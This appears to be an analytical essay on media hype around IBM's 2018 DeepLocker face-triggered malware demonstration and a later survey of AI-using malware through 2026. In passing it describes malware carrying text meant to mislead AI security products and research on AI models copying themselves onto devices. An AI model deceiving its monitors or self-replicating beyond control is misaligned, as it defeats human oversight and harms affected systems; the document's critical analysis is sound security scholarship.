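Menn opened his Reuters story with a "nightmare scenario" that "may already have arrived", namely AI programs that "can learn how to evade even the best defenses". DeepLocker's neural network learned only to recognise a face, not to evade defences. Later in the story, Menn reported that nobody had yet boasted of catching malware that clearly relied on machine learning, but he added that such programs might be too good to catch.

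Other outlets repeated the story, sometimes in stronger words. Carrier Management, a magazine for insurance executives, reprinted it. Menn had written that IBM's programs "could slip past" top-tier defences. The Synergia Foundation, a think tank, wrote in its summary of the story, *AI*, that they could do so "effortlessly" and that computer security was already facing its "worst nightmare".

Paganini (2018) headlined his article on the news site Security Affairs *DeepLocker – AI-powered malware are already among us*. The text describes IBM's proof of concept, largely in IBM's words, and mentions no attack. MSSP Alert (2018), a trade publication, described what IBM called a "new breed of malware" as a new breed of "AI-driven cyber weapon".

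Alan Zeichick wrote in Dark Reading's *Artificial Malevolence* that IBM "got everyone talking" at Black Hat, and that everyone he discussed AI with there thought attackers would probably use it. He called IBM's blog post "a paper", which wrongly suggests that it included methods and results other researchers could check.

IBM shared the blame with journalists for the exaggeration. It had suggested that attackers might already be using the technique, which a headline could easily turn into a claim that they were.

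### Supporters and sceptics

Jon DiMaggio, a senior threat analyst at Symantec, supported IBM's warning. He told Menn "I absolutely do believe we're going there" and predicted that AI would make attacks much harder to detect, but he did not mention any real case. Silicon UK's *IBM DeepLocker Turns AI Into Hacking Weapon* (2018) repeats the remark and credits Reuters, so the two articles report a single endorsement.

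Ilia Kolochenko, head of the security company High-Tech Bridge, told SecurityWeek that he saw "absolutely no reason for panic today". He argued that AI was still far from outperforming a criminal hacker's brain, that it would not invent substantially new hacking techniques, and that existing defences could reliably deal with whatever it did produce. Most of this does not apply to DeepLocker, because its neural network does no hacking. His point about existing defences is more relevant, but like G DATA's similar objection, it depends on how conspicuous the payload is.

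Chris Gonsalves, research director at the technology research firm The 2112 Group, raised a better objection in *Artificial Intelligence Risk* (Burt, 2018). He argued that few attackers would want to go to so much trouble for a single victim. He called it "nation-state level tradecraft" that should worry the head of a nuclear enrichment plant but that most security chiefs could put far down their list. Ordinary criminals wanted to hit as many people as possible and collect Bitcoin before somebody shut down their servers.

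IBM, by contrast, had argued that DeepLocker made this kind of attack feasible for attackers other than governments. Both can be right, because IBM was describing what attackers could do, while Gonsalves was considering what they would want to do. Free AI tools make the face recognition cheap, but they do much less to help an attacker get a doctored application onto the right person's computer, which Gonsalves expected to involve breaking into a trusted software supplier. He accepted that finance chiefs and other people with special access could be worthwhile targets, because attackers can often find out a lot about them.

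### The wider debate about AI in attacks

Silicon UK set DeepLocker beside *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a February 2018 report by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and others. More than two dozen British and American experts contributed to the report, warning that AI could allow large-scale and much more efficient attacks within five years. In a passage Burt quoted, they argued that attackers had so far faced a trade-off between the scale and effectiveness of their attacks, and that automation would ease it. Burt gave the example of phishing emails tailored to each recipient, which take a lot of labour.

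DeepLocker is an odd illustration of that argument. It may reach millions of computers, but it attacks one person, and the attacker still has to choose that person, collect photographs and train the network. The argument better fits attacks that AI helps prepare, because AI can prepare a separate one for each of many victims.

Three years later, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, published a more cautious report, *Machine Learning and Cybersecurity: Hype and Reality*. Bruce Schneier, co-author of the 1998 paper on environmental key generation, quoted its conclusions on his blog (Schneier, 2021). The report predicted that machine learning would bring defenders incremental advances but was unlikely to transform the industry "barring additional breakthroughs". It forecast no overall advantage for either attackers or defenders, though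 the technology might make particular strategies more appealing to one side or the other.

This last conclusion fits DeepLocker quite well. Face recognition makes it easier to target a person whose computer the attacker knows nothing about, which only a few attackers would find useful. The proviso about breakthroughs also proved important, because the AI-using malware that researchers have found since 2025 mostly relies on large language models, which write text and computer code on request and were far less capable in 2021.

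### DeepLocker in later research

Academic papers have continued to use DeepLocker as an example. *AI-Powered GUI Attack and Its Defensive Methods* (2020) calls it one of the "most recent and advanced examples" of AI-powered malware. *A Markov Game Model for AI-based Cyber Security Attack Mitigation* (2021) adopts the distinction between AI-aided and AI-embedded attacks and uses DeepLocker to illustrate the embedded kind. It considers only AI-aided attacks in its own analysis.

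Some of these papers also restated IBM's claims in stronger terms. IBM had called DeepLocker's trigger conditions "almost impossible to reverse engineer". According to *Blackbox Trojanising of Deep Learning Models* (2020), reverse engineering such malware to study it and build countermeasures is "not possible", because neural networks are black boxes. IBM's claim was already doubtful when the trigger was a face, and the paper's stronger claim is wrong.

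Wang, Liu and Cui were more careful in *EvilModel* (2021). They cited DeepLocker as an example of how people could abuse AI, but wrote about dealing with such attacks "once they are applied in real life". In *MalModel* (2024), Hua, Bai and colleagues noted that attackers usually have to craft triggers like DeepLocker's by hand for one particular model, which makes the triggers hard to use across many mobile applications.

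These citations show that the idea was influential, but they add no evidence that IBM's program worked as described.

### Stoecklin's forecast

Stoecklin told Menn that "we will see it two or three years from now", or between August 2020 and August 2021. He did not define "it", and may have meant malware that contains or calls an AI model, malware that uses AI to recognise and hide its target, or widespread use of AI in attacks.

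IBM's own specialists were still playing down the threat in 2024. In *Forget the fearmongering. To fight AI-generated malware, focus on cybersecurity fundamentals*, Kosinski reported that IBM's X-Force security team had yet to find attackers using AI to generate new malware in the wild. Ruben Boonen, who develops attack tools for X-Force's security tests, said that "we should not be too worried about AI-powered malware". He had not seen a demonstration of AI doing anything that was impossible without it. The article, on IBM's website, is undated, but it calls August 2023 "last summer", which places it in 2024.

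The article discusses three experimental programs from outside IBM but not DeepLocker. DeepLocker is at least a partial counterexample, because locking a payload to a face would be very hard without machine learning. Boonen did add that malware using AI might become a serious problem if the models kept improving.

The first cases came a year later. *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), published that November by Google Threat Intelligence Group, describes five malware families with novel AI features. *The Closed Quorum* (Fetterman, 2026) reports another program, which Cisco's Talos research group found. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, written for the AI company Anthropic, describe a worm from research published in June 2026. The table compares these cases.

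| Malware | In the wild? | What the AI did, or was meant to do |
|---|---|---|
| PROMPTSTEAL | Yes, against Ukraine in 2025 | Wrote commands for collecting documents and system information |
| QUIETVAULT | Yes, in 2025 | Looked for more passwords and similar secrets, using AI tools already on the victim's machine |
| FRUITSHELL | Yes, in 2025 | Nothing for the malware itself, which carries text meant to mislead AI-based security products |
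| PROMPTFLUX | No, experimental | Rewrote the malware's own code to avoid signatures |
| PROMPTLOCK | No, proof of concept | Wrote parts of a ransomware program while it ran |
| CLOSEDQUORUM | Not confirmed | Chose the next step of the attack |
| June 2026 worm | No, research only | Scanned a network, broke into machines and copied itself |

If Stoecklin meant malware that contains or calls AI, he was right that it would appear but expected it too soon. Google found APT28, a hacking group backed by the Russian government, using PROMPTSTEAL against Ukraine in June 2025, nearly four years after his forecast period ended. It was the first malware Google had seen querying a large language model in live operations, though an earlier attack could have used another kind of model.

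PROMPTSTEAL's design is also close to the opposite of DeepLocker's, which used a neural network to conceal the attacker's intentions. PROMPTSTEAL poses as an image generator, much as DeepLocker hid in a conferencing program, but it has to send requests over the internet to a model hosted by another company. Those requests are plain-English instructions to collect certain kinds of files, so the attacker's intentions are easy to read, and Google could print the requests in its report.

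PROMPTFLUX is closer to the self-altering viruses in IBM's history of malware evasion. Its author had switched off the function that rewrote the code, and the program could not yet break into a network. It relied on Google's Gemini model, and Google disabled the accounts and other assets connected with the malware.

In May 2026, Google described PROMPTSPY, another malware family, as a sign of a shift towards "autonomous attack orchestration", UPI reported. CLOSEDQUORUM, which Talos described that September, would be a large step in that direction. It is designed to steal passwords and cryptocurrency, and it chooses its next action by a vote among up to four commercial language models.

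Talos linked CLOSEDQUORUM's developer to posts on criminal forums about payment card fraud. But the public version lacked working credentials for the AI services, so Talos never saw the whole system run. The program also depends on outside companies' models, which may refuse requests or answer only a limited number. Unlike the headlines of 2018, Decipher's *Researchers Find Windows Malware With Autonomous C2 Functionality* (2026) said at the start that nobody had confirmed the malware's use in a real attack.

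The research worm is closer to IBM's idea of an AI-embedded attack, because it carries the AI model from one machine to the next. It did this on a cluster of powerful processors. Earlier research on malware with locally run language models had also needed server-class hardware, according to *From Billion-Scale to Million-Scale Language Models* (2026). DeepLocker did not need such hardware because recognising a face takes a much smaller model.

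Zhou and Freeman warned that the hardware barrier may not last. In their experiments, small models could already complete many of the steps needed to copy themselves onto cheap household devices, but made mistakes when combining the steps. Larger models completed the whole process in simplified tests. At the historical rate of improvement, small models would match that performance by the end of 2026, and worms built on them could follow soon after.

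This is a forecast of what models will be able to do, not a report of malware in the wild. The press kept that distinction this time. Nolan (2026) and Kovacs (2026) both used "could soon" in their headlines, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* and *Small AI Models Could Soon Self-Replicate on IoT Devices, Anthropic Warns*.

If Stoecklin meant malware that uses AI to recognise and hide its target, no documented case supports his forecast. None of the programs in the table has DeepLocker's design. They use AI to help decide what to do on a machine or how to do it, but not to recognise a chosen victim or supply a key that only the victim can unlock.

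Such malware might exist undetected, but an attack that nobody has seen would not fulfil Stoecklin's prediction that "we will see it". The technique is also unlikely to be common without anyone having noticed. Kaspersky found Gauss even though it could not read the payload, and if a successor were widely used, analysts would probably have found similar locked programs. A few very selective attacks would be much harder to rule out.

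Gonsalves's argument about motive may explain DeepLocker's lack of imitators. Golo Mühr of X-Force similarly told Kosinski that malware authors adopt a technology only when it offers a decent return on investment. He also expected AI to become common in malware once it was common in ordinary software. That expectation fits the later arrival of malware based on language models, but it does not explain why DeepLocker lacked imitators, since ordinary phones already had face recognition in 2018. A simpler explanation is that attackers who know a machine's name or location can lock a payload to it without training a neural network.

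The forecast is most accurate if "it" meant widespread use of AI in attacks, though it was still several years early. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in February, reported that AI was making attackers more productive at researching targets, deceiving people and developing malware. By the second quarter, Larsen (2026) wrote in *Adversaries Are Industrializing AI Across the Attack Lifecycle* that his team at Google was seeing attackers move from experimenting with AI to using it at "industrial scale".

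Google reported in May that criminals had used AI to develop a working exploit for a flaw unknown to the software's maker. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026), the criminals planned to attack many victims, but errors in implementing the exploit probably interfered with that plan.

Two more cases followed that summer. *China's AI-Enabled APT Operations Are Getting Interesting* (Uren, 2026) described a Chinese espionage group using AI to expand its collection of malware. *AI helped build Gryxa malware operation, report says* (Lagonsin, 2026) described criminals who built a whole toolkit with a commercial AI coding agent. The security company ReliaQuest linked the toolkit to 324 computers.

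The exploit and these two cases are AI-aided in IBM's terms, because AI helped attackers build their tools. They support the *Malicious Use* report's general argument about automation more than they support IBM's warning about DeepLocker.

### A warning or an advertisement?

Demonstrations such as DeepLocker can help defenders prepare for an attack before anyone uses it. Even Gonsalves thought imagining future attacks was an important step in improving defences. But a demonstration can also teach attackers a method and promote the company that presents it.

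There is little sign that DeepLocker taught attackers much. IBM kept the code private, the basic method had been public for twenty years, and no documented attack has copied the design. The publicity could still do some harm by diverting attention from ordinary security problems. Gonsalves told Burt that discussing AI-powered weapons was a "distraction" for any security chief who had not dealt with basics such as controlling privileged accounts.

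IBM also had a commercial interest in the subject, since it sells security products. Its blog post urged defenders to "lean into the power of AI". The advice also suited much of the industry, as Zeichick had found seemingly every exhibitor at Black Hat promoting AI. IBM's interest does not make the warning false, but it is a good reason to ask for measurements, which IBM did not publish.

By 2024, Kosinski was reporting on IBM's website that many experts considered talk of AI malware speculation and "more than a little marketing". IBM had become much less alarmed about AI malware, but the article still recommended AI for defence and cited IBM's estimate that extensive use of AI and automation cut the average cost of a data breach by 1.88 million dollars.
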